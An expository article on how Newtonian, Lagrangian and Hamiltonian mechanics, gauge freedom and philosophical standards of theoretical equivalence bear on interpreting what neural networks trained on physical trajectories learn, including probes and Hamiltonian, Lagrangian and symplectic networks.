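# Equivalent formulations of physical laws and unfamiliar encodings in neural networks

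## What does it mean to write one physical law in several ways?

Classical mechanics, which describes how bodies move under forces, has three main formulations, named after Isaac Newton, Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton. They use different quantities and equations but predict the same motions for a very wide range of systems. Physicists can also choose the coordinates in which they describe a system. In some theories, such as electromagnetism, they can change part of the description without changing anything an instrument could measure.

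This freedom complicates the study of neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers train networks on records of physical motion and then ask whether a network has learned the law behind the motion. Ordinary training does not steer a network towards the textbook form of that law, so the network may hold a correct law in variables or a form that physicists do not normally use. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) call such an unfamiliar encoding "alien physics".

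### One spring in three formulations

A mass of 1 is attached to the end of a spring of stiffness 4 and moves without friction. Its displacement from its resting position is x, its velocity is ẋ and its acceleration is ẍ, where each dot stands for a rate of change in time. Someone pulls the mass out to x = 1 and lets go at time t = 0, so the velocity starts at zero.

Newton's formulation works with forces. The spring pulls the mass back with a force of −4x, and Newton's second law equates force with mass times acceleration. Since the mass is 1,

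ẍ = −4x.

The solution has to be a function whose second derivative is −4 times itself. The function cos 2t satisfies this, since its first derivative is −2 sin 2t and its second is −4 cos 2t. It also gives a position of 1 and a velocity of zero at t = 0. An equation of this kind has only one solution for a given starting position and velocity, so x(t) = cos 2t. The mass swings between 1 and −1 and completes a cycle every π units of time.

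Lagrange's formulation starts from energies. The kinetic energy of the mass is ½ẋ² and the potential energy in the spring is ½ · 4 · x² = 2x². The Lagrangian is the first minus the second:

L = ½ẋ² − 2x².

The Euler-Lagrange equation turns this function into a law of motion:

d/dt (∂L/∂ẋ) − ∂L/∂x = 0.

The symbol ∂ means a derivative with respect to one variable while the others stay fixed. Here ∂L/∂ẋ = ẋ, whose rate of change is ẍ, and ∂L/∂x = −4x. The Euler-Lagrange equation becomes ẍ + 4x = 0, which is Newton's equation, so the same starting conditions give x(t) = cos 2t. The law can also be stated in terms of whole paths. A path's action is the total of L added up over time along the path. The mass takes a path whose action stays the same, to first order, under small alterations that keep the end points fixed. Holm (2024) proves in *31 Lectures in Geometric Mechanics* that this principle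 and the Euler-Lagrange equation are equivalent.

Hamilton's formulation replaces velocity with momentum, p, and uses a function called the Hamiltonian, which for the spring is the total energy:

H = ½p² + 2x².

Hamilton's equations are ẋ = ∂H/∂p and ṗ = −∂H/∂x. For the spring, they give ẋ = p and ṗ = −4x. These two first-order equations replace one second-order equation. Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives ẍ = −4x again. The solution is x(t) = cos 2t with p(t) = −2 sin 2t. Substituting both into H gives 2 sin² 2t + 2 cos² 2t, which always equals 2, so the energy is constant.

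Holm proves this agreement for any number of particles, not just for a spring, as long as the forces derive from a potential, meaning that each force is the downhill slope of a potential energy. Friction does not meet that condition. Butterfield (2005), in *On Symmetry and Conserved Quantities in Classical Mechanics*, warns that deriving Lagrange's equations from Newton's law requires several assumptions about forces and constraints that later, more geometric treatments tend to leave unstated. Most physics textbooks treat the formulations as different notations for one theory, a view that North (2019) disputes on philosophical grounds in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*.

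The derivations can still differ a good deal. North works through a pendulum of length l, at an angle θ from the vertical, in all three formulations and reaches lθ̈ = −g sin θ each time, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Newton's derivation requires the tension in the string, which then drops out of the result. Lagrange's derivation doesn't include the tension, so failing to find it there would not show that the solution is wrong.

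### The Legendre transform

The Hamiltonian above can be derived with the Legendre transform. This transform rewrites a function, without losing information, so that the function's slope becomes the independent variable.

The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hamiltonian Dynamics* set out the procedure. Start with a function F(v) and compute its slope, s = dF/dv. Turn that relation round, so that v becomes a function of s. Then form

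G(s) = s · v(s) − F(v(s)).

For the kinetic energy F = ½mv², the slope s = mv is the momentum. Substituting v = s/m gives G = s²/m − s²/2m = s²/2m, which is the same kinetic energy written in terms of momentum.

In mechanics the transform acts on the velocity and leaves the position alone. For the spring, the slope of L with respect to velocity is p = ∂L/∂ẋ = ẋ. Then

H = pẋ − L = p² − (½p² − 2x²) = ½p² + 2x².

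The potential energy has a minus sign in L and a plus sign in H because the transform subtracts L. With a mass of 1, momentum and velocity have the same numerical value, so the change from one to the other is easy to miss. With a mass of 3, the momentum would be 3ẋ, and for North's pendulum it is ml²θ̇, which is not mass times velocity in the everyday sense. H is also not always the energy. According to the MIT notes, H can stay constant in rotating coordinates while the energy changes.

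Applying a second Legendre transform to G gives back F, so a physicist can pass between Lagrange's form and Hamilton's in either direction. The procedure works only if each slope belongs to exactly one velocity. The function ½mv² meets this condition because its slope rises steadily with v, but 3v fails because its slope is 3 everywhere and so doesn't determine v. With several velocities, the condition is that the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the velocities has a nonzero determinant. Butterfield notes that the same condition allows one to solve Lagrange's equations for the accelerations.

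### States and coordinates

The position and velocity of the mass at one moment together determine how it will move next, and so do its position and momentum. Position alone is not enough, because at x = 0 the mass could be moving left or right at speed 2. Quantities that together determine how a system will evolve are called its state variables.

Phase space is the space of all possible states of a system, with one point for each state. For a particle that moves along a line, it is a plane. In lecture notes from Durham University, for example, the point (0, 10) represents a particle at the origin with a velocity of 10. A system of n particles in ordinary space needs 6n numbers, three for each position and three for each velocity or momentum. As a system moves, its state traces a curve through phase space. The spring's curve is an ellipse that runs from (x, p) = (1, 0) through (0, −2), (−1,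 0) and (0, 2), then back to the start.

Nothing obliges anyone to label these points with x and p. Suppose that someone describes the spring by a = x + p and b = x − p. A physicist would object to adding a position to a momentum, but the two numbers fix the state perfectly well, since x = (a + b)/2 and p = (a − b)/2. In these variables the law reads

ȧ = −1.5a − 2.5b and ḃ = 2.5a + 1.5b.

Few people would recognise a spring in that, yet it predicts every motion of the spring exactly. A different choice makes the law simpler than the textbook version. Let r be the square root of 4x² + p², and let φ be the angle for which 2x = r cos φ and p = −r sin φ. Then r never changes, and φ grows at a constant rate of 2. The whole law is now "r stays fixed and φ advances steadily", with no force in it anywhere. (The angle has no definite value when the mass sits still at x = 0, so this description needs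 a patch at that one point.)

Some formulations keep their form under more changes of coordinates than others. Newton's equation is simple in Cartesian coordinates but gains extra terms in polar coordinates, while the Euler-Lagrange equation has the same form in any position coordinates. Hamilton's equations keep their form even under some changes that mix positions with momenta, called canonical transformations.

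### Gauge freedom

A change of coordinates gives each state a new label. With gauge freedom, by contrast, many descriptions correspond to the same physical situation. As a trivial example, adding 7 to the spring's potential energy changes both L and H but not the motion, because the equations of motion contain only derivatives of the potential energy.

The standard example comes from electromagnetism. Physicists often compute the electric field **E** and the magnetic field **B** from two auxiliary quantities, a scalar potential Φ and a vector potential **A**:

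**B** = ∇ × **A** and **E** = −∇Φ − (1/c) ∂**A**/∂t,

where c is the speed of light, ∇Φ is the gradient of Φ (its slope in each direction) and ∇ × **A** is the curl of **A**, which measures how **A** circulates around a point. Now choose any smooth function χ of space and time. As Jackson and Okun (2001), in *Historical roots of gauge invariance*, set out, one may replace **A** with **A** + ∇χ and Φ with Φ − (1/c) ∂χ/∂t. The magnetic field stays the same because the curl of a gradient is always zero. The electric field stays the same because the two alterations cancel.

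For a uniform magnetic field of strength B along the z axis, one valid potential is **A** = (0, Bx, 0) and another is **A** = (−By, 0, 0). They point in different directions but differ only by the gradient of Bxy, so no measurement of the fields could favour one over the other. Franz Neumann and Wilhelm Weber arrived at different vector potentials in the 1840s, and according to Jackson and Okun, the dispute lasted until Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1870 that the two were physically equivalent. Hermann Weyl introduced the English term "gauge invariance" for this freedom in 1929.

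### How a network learns from trajectories

A trajectory is a list of a system's states at successive moments. With a time step of 0.1, the spring's list begins (1, 0), (0.980, −0.397). During training, the network receives one or more states and predicts the next one. The training procedure measures the error, usually as the average squared difference between the predicted and true states, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, generated 5,000 series of 65 steps each from springs with different frequencies and used them to train small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

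The data in such an experiment contain positions and velocities, but not force, stiffness or energy. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Some of these, alone or in combination, may track one of the missing quantities. A quantity that a network computes internally but that does not appear in its data is called a latent variable.

Researchers look for a chosen quantity in a network's activations by training a probe, a small model that reads the quantity from them. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe. They freeze the network's weights, record its activations h, and find the matrix W and offset b for which Wh + b comes closest to the true value of the quantity. They then test the probe on systems outside the range of the training data. They keep the probe simple because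 a more powerful one might compute the quantity itself, and they could then wrongly attribute the result to the network.

Symbolic regression turns numbers into a formula by searching through expressions built from simple operations and favouring short ones that fit. Given the spring's positions and accelerations, it should return −4x. Given a and b from the example above, it would return the stranger pair of equations, because it can only build formulas from the variables it receives. Internò and colleagues applied it to the output of a probe for internal energy on a network trained to predict turbulent gas. The search returned 1.48 times the pressure, where the true factor is 1.5.

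### What a search for force can miss

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. For a single spring, the force is −4x, so a linear probe will find "force" in any network that keeps a copy of x. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, give a less obvious example. They trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum, and a linear probe recovered the energy with a perfect R² of 1.00. They then overwrote the part of the activations that encoded energy with the value from a different state. The prediction barely changed, and its changes had a correlation of −0.01 with the changes in energy. When they instead read the pendulum's turning point from the same activations, the correlation was 0.97. The test overwrites only one direction in the activations, so it could miss a network that stores energy in several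 places at once. Even so, the perfect probe score did not establish that the network used energy to make its predictions.

Failed searches are harder to interpret than successful ones. Internò and colleagues looked for the gravitational force in a transformer trained on planetary orbits. A linear probe on the frozen network gave values that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When they instead retrained the whole network to output force from a small dataset, a method other researchers had used to test for Newtonian mechanics, the correlation fell to 0.05. The stars in the small dataset all had the same mass, and the retraining had damaged the network's encoding of speed and radius. A researcher who saw only the second result might have concluded that the original network did not represent gravity.

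A careful probe can fail to find a quantity in a network that predicts correctly, because the network's calculation may not need it. Kantamneni and colleagues give a simple example that applies directly to the spring. Suppose a network is given an acceleration of −4 at x = 1 and must predict the acceleration at x = 0.5. It can divide −4 by 1 to get the spring's constant, then multiply by 0.5. It can also halve the old acceleration, because the new displacement is half the old one. Both methods give −2, but the second never computes the constant.

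The same can happen with a whole law of motion. For the spring with a time step of 0.1, the next state follows from a fixed table of four numbers:

next x = 0.980x + 0.099p and next p = −0.397x + 0.980p.

Up to rounding, the table gives the exact next position and velocity for every starting point. In their tests on frictionless springs, Kantamneni and colleagues found the best evidence for a method of this kind, though the evidence was weaker for springs with damping. The table depends on the spring's stiffness k, but k is not one of its entries. For a mass of 1 and a time step Δt, the entries are cos(√k Δt), which appears twice, sin(√k Δt)/√k and −√k sin(√k Δt). A linear probe for k, or for the force −kx, may therefore score badly on a network that uses the table. It may score just as badly on a network that has no law, only separate rules for soft springs, stiff springs and the starting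 positions it met in training. A low score does not show whether the law is absent or the researcher has looked for it in the wrong form.

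## When do two formulations state the same physics?

Deciding whether a network holds a familiar law in an unfamiliar form requires a standard for when two formulations express the same law. Philosophers of physics have proposed several, mostly to settle arguments about human-written theories. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) reviews them.

### Predictions and interpretation

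Two theories are empirically equivalent if they apply to the same situations and always give the same predictions. Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's general relativity are not empirically equivalent, because they differ measurably about Mercury's orbit, though they agree closely about the Earth's. Most philosophers think two theories must be empirically equivalent to state the same physics. Some, including Hans Reichenbach, have held that empirical equivalence is also enough. One argument for this view is that a theory has no meaningful content beyond what people can test.

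A common counterexample comes from quantum mechanics. In Louis de Broglie and David Bohm's version, particles always have definite positions and the world is deterministic, while in the standard version particles do not have definite positions and measurement results are random. The two versions arguably give the same predictions for every experiment, yet Weatherall notes that people rarely regard them as one theory.

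A stricter standard also requires the two theories to describe the same things. The same mathematics can describe a grain of pollen jostled by water and the price of a share. Replacing "position" with "price" translates one theory into the other, but they are still theories of different things. *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (De Haro, 2019) therefore distinguishes a weak standard from a strong one. The weak standard requires the two formulations to match in their mathematics and in the structure of what they describe. The strong standard requires them to describe the very same things.

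In string theory, a proposed account of gravity and particles, a theory in which one dimension of space is a circle of radius R matches, quantity by quantity, a theory in which the radius is 1/R in suitable units. Some philosophers conclude that both theories describe one underlying structure. Others, including Butterfield, object that R and 1/R are different radii.

A network's activations come without labels, so a researcher has to interpret them, for instance by reading one number as a position and another as a velocity. Formal standards can help by showing which interpretations the mathematics permits.

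### Formal standards

The strictest formal standard of equivalence requires every model of one theory to have an exact structural copy among the models of the other. A model is a mathematical description of one possible system, such as a phase space and a Hamiltonian. In *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, Barrett rejects this standard because theories that differ only in a sign convention fail it. For example, some physicists write the spacetime metric with one plus sign and three minus signs, while others reverse all four. The choice has no physical consequences, but the resulting models are not structural copies of each other.

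In the 1970s the philosopher Clark Glymour proposed a standard called definitional equivalence. Two theories meet it if all the vocabulary of each can be defined in terms of the other's, so that translating a statement into the other theory and back gives an equivalent statement. The standard works best for theories written as axioms in formal logic, which physical theories seldom are. In electromagnetism, many different potentials produce the same electric and magnetic fields, so a translation from fields into potentials has no unique result. By Glymour's reasoning, the theory written with potentials and the theory written with fields would be different theories. Physicists nevertheless use them interchangeably, because they regard potentials that differ by a gauge transformation as descriptions of the same situation.

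Categorical equivalence takes this practice into account. A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them. For a physical theory, the objects are its models, and the arrows are the changes that preserve a model's structure, such as a relabelling of coordinates. Two theories are categorically equivalent if there is a translation from the models of one to the models of the other that meets these conditions:

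- Every model of the second theory is the translation of some model of the first, apart from differences that a reversible arrow can remove.
- The arrows between any two models correspond one to one with the arrows between their translations.
- The translation preserves the empirical content of each model.

The theory with potentials and the theory with fields are equivalent if and only if the arrows include gauge transformations. Choosing the arrows therefore means choosing the allowed transformations, which are the changes under which two laws count as the same in a test.

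The philosopher Laurenz Hudetz argues that this standard can be too easy to meet. Someone could draw arrows between featureless points to copy the arrows of a real theory, and the two categories would be equivalent even though the points describe nothing. Hudetz would also require that each model's internal structure be recoverable from its translation. Weatherall is not sure this is a real problem, since a rich enough pattern of arrows may already determine the internal structure.

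### Barrett's result for Lagrange and Hamilton

Barrett used categorical equivalence to test whether Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are equivalent, and found that the answer depends on how the two theories are specified. The proofs cover systems for which the Legendre transform is smooth and invertible everywhere.

Suppose first that a Lagrangian model consists of positions, velocities and a function L, and a Hamiltonian model consists of positions, momenta and a function H. The arrows between models are relabellings of the positions that carry the velocities or momenta along and preserve L or H. Under this specification the two theories are equivalent, which makes the usual textbook claim precise. The Legendre transform translates between them and leaves the particles' paths unchanged.

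Hamilton's equations, however, need only H and a symplectic form, a rule that assigns areas to small patches of phase space. They do not need phase space to be divided into positions and momenta, and without that division more changes count as arrows. For H = x² + p², a quarter turn that replaces x with −p and p with x preserves both H and all areas. No relabelling of positions can produce this turn, because it mixes position with momentum. Some phase spaces, such as the surface of a sphere, cannot be divided into positions and momenta in this way. Hamiltonian mechanics in this general form is not equivalent to Lagrangian mechanics.

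Barrett's last specification ignores the values of L and H and keeps only the motion of the state. Consider a free particle with L = v² or L = 2v², where v is its velocity. Both functions give motion at constant velocity, so the two Lagrangian models count as the same. Their Legendre transforms differ:

L = v² gives p = 2v and H = p²/4.

L = 2v² gives p = 4v and H = p²/8.

A particle with p = 4 moves at speed 2 under the first Hamiltonian and at speed 1 under the second. The two Hamiltonian models therefore count as different, and the theories are again inequivalent.

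Barrett concludes that the question has no answer until someone has specified both theories and chosen a standard. Barrett still rejects some standards, finding it too strict to require that the theories be structural copies and too loose to count any two consistent theories as equivalent.

### The argument over which form is more basic

North lists mathematical and metaphysical differences between the formulations and suggests that these may be significant enough to make the formulations distinct theories. In an earlier argument, from 2009, North takes the structure that a theory's mathematics requires to be the structure of the world according to that theory. Since Hamiltonian mechanics can do without the division into positions and momenta, North concludes that it requires less structure than Lagrangian mechanics and is a different theory. Barrett replies that reading theories this way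 would also make the two sign conventions for the spacetime metric count as different theories.

Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, agrees that the theories are inequivalent but favours Lagrange's. Whatever forces act on a classical system, its velocity is the rate of change of its position. Lagrangian mechanics includes this fact from the start because velocity is one of its state variables. Hamiltonian mechanics allows a function such as H = ½p² + p, for which ẋ = p + 1, so a particle with zero momentum moves. To exclude such cases, Curiel has to restrict H to a quadratic function of the momenta plus a potential energy, which he considers artificial.

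Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala (2023) make the opposite case in *Hamiltonian Privilege*. They hold that the more general of two frameworks is the more fundamental, and they derive Hamiltonian mechanics from two conditions. The states of a system's parts and the state of the whole must determine each other, and the present state must determine all past and future states. Lagrangian mechanics also requires what they call motion equivalence, meaning that a system's path through ordinary space and its path through phase space must determine each other.

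A photon, treated as a classical particle, violates motion equivalence. It always travels at the speed of light, so its path determines the direction of its momentum but not the magnitude, and no Legendre transform can recover the momentum from the velocity. Hunt and colleagues also derive Curiel's quadratic restriction from a strong version of motion equivalence, which weakens the objection that the restriction is artificial.

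Each side's conclusion depends on which systems it counts as classical. Curiel's restriction rules out the classical photon, while Hunt and colleagues leave out friction and other processes that dissipate energy. Neither argument affects the spring in the previous section, whose Legendre transform is reversible.

### Systems with gauge freedom

When a system has gauge freedom, the Legendre transform from its Lagrangian to its Hamiltonian formulation can't be reversed. Barrett conjectured that the two formulations of such systems would be inequivalent by any reasonable standard, but Bradley (2025) proves an equivalence for many of them in *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics*.

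For example, the Lagrangian L = ½(ẋ − ẏ)² stays the same when the same function of time is added to both x and y, so the equations of motion cannot determine x and y separately. The momenta are ẋ − ẏ and −(ẋ − ẏ), which always add up to zero. Many pairs of velocities give the same pair of momenta, so the Legendre transform has no inverse. If we treat all states with the same values of x − y and ẋ − ẏ as one state, and write z for x − y, the Lagrangian becomes ½ż² and the Hamiltonian becomes ½p², which describe an ordinary free particle. The Legendre transform between them has an inverse.

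Bradley's general procedure first discards states at which the equations of motion have no consistent solution, then merges states that differ only by a gauge transformation, on both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian sides. The resulting Lagrangian and Hamiltonian models are categorically equivalent.

The proof assumes a technical condition on the Lagrangian, and Bradley points out two further weaknesses. The Lagrangian side's rule for areas comes from the Hamiltonian side, so a critic could object that the proof adds Hamiltonian structure to a Lagrangian theory. The second weakness is that merging the states in general relativity leaves a theory with no meaningful change over time.

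### One motion with several Lagrangians

Even within Lagrange's formulation, the motion does not determine a unique L. For the spring of the previous section, L = ½ẋ² − 2x². Adding xẋ, the time derivative of ½x², leaves the equation of motion unchanged, because the new term adds ẋ to both d/dt (∂L/∂ẋ) and ∂L/∂x, and the two cancel in the Euler-Lagrange equation. The same is true of the total time derivative of any function of position and time. It changes the action only by the difference between the function's values at the two ends of the path, which is the same for every path because the ends are fixed.

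The momentum changes from ẋ to ẋ + x, while the energy remains ½ẋ² + 2x². This change is a canonical transformation, so Hamilton's equations keep their form.

Two Lagrangians can differ by more than a total derivative and still describe the same motion. Hojman, Gamboa and Méndez (2012), in *Dynamics determines Geometry*, recount the history of the search for all Lagrangians that fit a given motion. In the 1890s Gaston Darboux showed that any single second-order equation in one variable has a Lagrangian, and that the choice is not unique even apart from total derivatives. Jesse Douglas settled the case of two variables in 1941. Depending on the equations, such a system may have no Lagrangian, exactly one apart from total derivatives, or infinitely many.

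Two equal oscillators belong to the last group. Let each have a mass and stiffness of 1, with positions x and y and velocities vx and vy. The standard Lagrangian is

L = (vx² + vy² − x² − y²)/2.

It gives ẍ = −x and ÿ = −y. Now consider

L' = vx·vy − xy.

Here ∂L'/∂vx = vy and ∂L'/∂x = −y, so the equation for x gives ÿ = −y. The equation for y gives ẍ = −x in the same way. L and L' have identical solutions, although they do not differ by a total time derivative. (Networks trained to learn a Lagrangian face the same lack of uniqueness.)

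The two Lagrangians disagree about momentum. According to L, the momentum that belongs to x is vx. According to L', it is vy, the velocity of the other oscillator. They also disagree about energy:

E = (vx² + vy² + x² + y²)/2 and E' = vx·vy + xy.

If the oscillators are released from rest at x = 1 and y = −1, then E = 1 and E' = −1, and both values stay constant. Marmo, Morandi and Mukunda (2009) list vx·vy + xy among the conserved quantities of the standard system in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory and the Analogy Between Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, but it is not the energy of that system. A researcher who found this quantity in a network's activations could easily dismiss it as a mistake, even though it is the energy for L'.

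The link between symmetry and conservation changes too. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that each continuous symmetry of a Lagrangian has a matching conserved quantity. In the simplest case, if small changes δx and δy leave the Lagrangian unchanged, the conserved quantity is the momentum of x times δx plus the momentum of y times δy. A small rotation of the xy plane, with δx = −y and δy = x in units of the rotation angle, leaves the Lagrangian unchanged, so the conserved quantity is the angular momentum, x·vy − y·vx.

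A rotation changes L', but a squeeze, which stretches x and shrinks y by the same factor, so that δx = x and δy = −y, leaves it unchanged. The momenta of L' are vy and vx, so the conserved quantity is vy·x − vx·y, which is the same angular momentum. Physicists usually explain the conservation of angular momentum by the fact that space has no preferred direction, but with L' it follows from the squeeze symmetry instead.

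### How equivalent forms can part

As long as the two oscillators run undisturbed, no record of their motion can favour L over L'. The two forms stop agreeing when someone extends them. Suppose a physicist wants to stiffen the x spring and subtracts ½εx² from the Lagrangian, where ε is a small number. With L the equations become

ẍ = −(1 + ε)x and ÿ = −y,

as intended. With L' they become

ẍ = −x and ÿ = −y − εx.

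The x oscillator moves just as before, and it now drives the other one. Likewise, if a network held L' and a researcher edited it on the assumption that it held L, the edit would produce the wrong motion, even though the network's original predictions were perfect.

The two forms differ more sharply in quantum mechanics. In the variables s = (x + y)/√2 and d = (x − y)/√2, L' is the Lagrangian of an oscillator in s minus that of an oscillator in d. The minus sign doesn't affect the classical motion, but it reverses the sign of the second oscillator's energy. A quantum oscillator of this frequency has energies of ½, 1½, 2½ and so on, in units of the reduced Planck constant. In the standard theory the energies of the two oscillators add, giving levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on, whereas in the theory built on L' one is subtracted from the other, giving every integer and so no lowest level.

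Hojman and colleagues give an example in which the classical equations do not determine whether a particle can have an exact position. The example relies on the Poisson bracket, a rule that combines any two quantities into a third. The rate of change of a quantity is its bracket with H, so H and the bracket determine the motion. In the textbook form of mechanics, the bracket of x with its momentum is 1 and the bracket of x with y is 0. When physicists turn a classical theory into a quantum one, the brackets determine which quantities can have exact values at the same time. For example, x and its momentum can't both have exact values in a quantum state, because their bracket is not zero.

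A simple case of their system is a particle in a plane with

ẍ = −ω²x + θω²ẏ and ÿ = −ω²y − θω²ẋ,

where ω and θ are constants. The particle feels a pull towards the centre and a sideways force like that of a magnetic field. One Hamiltonian structure for these equations uses

H₁ = ½(ẋ² + ẏ²) + ½ω²(x² + y²),

with a bracket of 0 between x and y and a bracket of θω² between ẋ and ẏ. A second structure uses the variables u = ẋ − θω²y and w = ẏ + θω²x, and

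H₂ = ½(u² + w²) + ½ω²(x² + y²),

with a bracket of θ between x and y and a bracket of 0 between u and w. Both structures give exactly the equations above. In the quantum theory built on H₁, the particle can have exact values of x and y at once. In the theory built on H₂ it cannot, so a wave function that depends on both x and y does not exist.

Direct calculation gives the same energy levels for both quantum theories in this simple case, although Hojman and colleagues also conclude that the levels differ. Their full system has a further constant B, and there the levels do differ when θB is greater than 1. The energy in the first theory then has no lower limit, while the energy in the second is a sum of squares and cannot be negative.

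Descriptions with different brackets can still lead to the same quantum theory. Hojman and colleagues compare two such descriptions of a charged particle in a uniform magnetic field, one in positions and momenta and the other in positions and velocities. But for the particle with the sideways force, no one could tell from its classical trajectories alone, however precise the data, which of the two quantum theories was correct.

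## What do networks learn when a formulation is built in?

A researcher can choose a network's formulation in advance by having it output a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian instead of the next state. The equations of mechanics then determine the motion from that function. Such a network must contain a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian, but not necessarily the textbook one, because the same motion can have several of either.

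### Hamiltonian networks

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network that takes positions q and momenta p and outputs one number, H. They never gave it the correct value of this number. A prediction takes three steps:

1. The network computes H from q and p.
2. The program differentiates the network to find ∂H/∂q and ∂H/∂p, using the same automatic method by which training finds how the error depends on each weight.
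3. Hamilton's equations give the motion, q̇ = ∂H/∂p and ṗ = −∂H/∂q, and a numerical integrator adds up these rates over time.

Training compares the computed q̇ and ṗ with the true ones, so it requires data on positions, momenta and their rates of change. A researcher can estimate the rates from successive observations.

The network conserves its own H for a simple reason. By the chain rule,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)q̇ + (∂H/∂p)ṗ = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

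This holds for any weights, including random ones, apart from small errors that the integrator adds. Suppose a network trained on the spring from the first section learns H = ½p² + 2.1x² instead of ½p² + 2x². If the mass starts from rest at x = 1, the learned H stays at 2.1 throughout the predicted motion. The true energy, which should stay at 2, swings between 2 and 2.1 but doesn't drift beyond that range.

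Greydanus and colleagues trained a Hamiltonian network on 25 noisy trajectories of a frictionless spring and compared it with an ordinary network of the same size trained to output q̇ and ṗ directly. The two made similar errors on single predictions. In long simulations, the energy drifted with the ordinary network but stayed nearly constant with the Hamiltonian network. For two bodies orbiting each other, the Hamiltonian network's energy error was several orders of magnitude smaller.

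The built-in law can also override the data. When Greydanus and colleagues trained their Hamiltonian network on recordings of a real pendulum, which lost a little energy to friction, the network still roughly conserved energy.

In these tests the learned scalar closely matched the true energy, apart from an added constant. Ober-Blöbaum and Offen (2021), in *Variational Learning of Euler–Lagrange Dynamics from Data*, give the general rule that once the symplectic form is fixed, the motion determines H up to a constant. The researcher fixes the form by labelling which input momentum belongs to which position.

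The two oscillators from the previous section show that what a Hamiltonian network learns depends on those labels. The network can learn the ordinary energy E if the researcher pairs x with vx and y with vy. Pairing x with vy and y with vx instead leads it to learn E' = vx·vy + xy from the same recordings.

For some inputs, there is no correct H to learn. Suppose two particles of different masses, m₁ and m₂, are joined by a spring of stiffness k, and the researcher supplies velocities instead of momenta. Hamilton's equations for the positions then require H = ½v₁² + ½v₂² + U(x₁, x₂). To give the right accelerations, U must have slope k(x₁ − x₂)/m₁ in the x₁ direction and −k(x₁ − x₂)/m₂ in the x₂ direction. Differentiating the first slope with respect to x₂ gives −k/m₁, and differentiating the second with respect to x₁ gives −k/m₂. These must be equal for a smooth function, so no such U exists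 unless the masses are equal. Inputs that satisfy Hamilton's equations in their usual form are called canonical coordinates.

### Lagrangian networks

*Lagrangian Neural Networks* (Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for momenta by having the network take positions q and velocities q̇ and output a Lagrangian. Training compares predicted accelerations with true ones.

The Euler-Lagrange equation contains the time derivative of ∂L/∂q̇. For a single coordinate, expanding it by the chain rule gives

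(∂²L/∂q̇²) q̈ + (∂²L/∂q∂q̇) q̇ = ∂L/∂q,

and solving for the acceleration gives

q̈ = [∂L/∂q − (∂²L/∂q∂q̇) q̇] / (∂²L/∂q̇²).

For the spring's Lagrangian, ½ẋ² − 2x², the numerator is −4x and the denominator is 1, so ẍ = −4x. With several coordinates, the denominator becomes a matrix M that contains the second derivatives of L with respect to each pair of velocities. The formula is then

q̈ = M⁻¹[∇L − Cq̇],

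where ∇L contains the derivatives of L with respect to the positions and C contains the mixed derivatives. M is called the velocity Hessian, or the mass matrix, because in simple cases its entries are the masses. It is the matrix that must have a nonzero determinant for the Legendre transform to work.

Using second derivatives has practical drawbacks. The time to invert M grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. The network can't use ReLU, a popular activation function whose graph is two straight lines, because its second derivative is zero.

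Cranmer and colleagues trained their Lagrangian network on 600,000 random states of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. An ordinary network reached almost the same training error, but over simulations of 100 steps its energy error averaged 8% of the maximum potential energy, compared with 0.4% for the Lagrangian network.

They also simulated a particle moving near the speed of light, whose momentum is not proportional to its velocity. A Hamiltonian network failed when it received velocities and succeeded when it received the correct momenta. The Lagrangian network succeeded with velocities. (The Lagrangian in this test uses the relativistic kinetic energy, (1 − q̇²)^(−1/2) − 1, where standard relativity has −(1 − q̇²)^(1/2). The momentum is a complicated function of velocity in both cases, so the comparison still works.)

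A Lagrangian network also conserves a scalar of its own. In a blog post with the same title as the paper *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, Greydanus points out that the Legendre transform converts any learned Lagrangian into a Hamiltonian. This Hamiltonian, q̇·∂L/∂q̇ − L, stays constant along the network's predicted motion.

Unlike momenta, velocities don't come with labels that pair them with positions, so the training data allow more choices of L. For the two oscillators, the textbook L gives an M with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while L' = vx·vy − xy gives an M with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. L, L' and aL + bL', for any numbers a and b whose squares differ, all give the same motion and therefore the same training error.

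### Symplectic networks

Under Hamilton's equations, a small patch of starting states in phase space may stretch and bend over time, but its area stays the same. With more than one position coordinate, the preserved quantity is the sum of the areas the patch covers in each position-momentum plane. Maps that preserve this quantity are called symplectic.

*SympNets* (2020) builds this property into the network's structure. Each module is a simple symplectic map, and a chain of symplectic maps is also symplectic, so the network preserves area whatever its weights are. The paper proves that such chains can approximate any symplectic map. The network takes a position and momentum and outputs the next ones directly, so unlike the original Hamiltonian network, it doesn't need rates of change or an integrator.

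Two modules are enough for a rough model of the spring with a time step of 0.1. The first changes only the momentum, p' = p − 0.4x, and the second changes only the position, x' = x + 0.1p'. Together they give

x' = 0.96x + 0.1p and p' = −0.4x + p.

The determinant of this table, which is the factor by which each step multiplies areas, is 0.96 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1. If both changes used the old values instead, the factor would be 1.04, so every patch would grow by 4% per step and the mass would spiral outwards.

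The two-module version exactly conserves 2x² + ½p² − 0.2xp, which differs from the spring's true energy by the last term. That term comes from the size of the time step and has no counterpart in the spring's physics. In one step from (x, p) = (1, 0) to (0.96, −0.4), the conserved quantity stays at 2, while the true energy falls from 2 to about 1.92.

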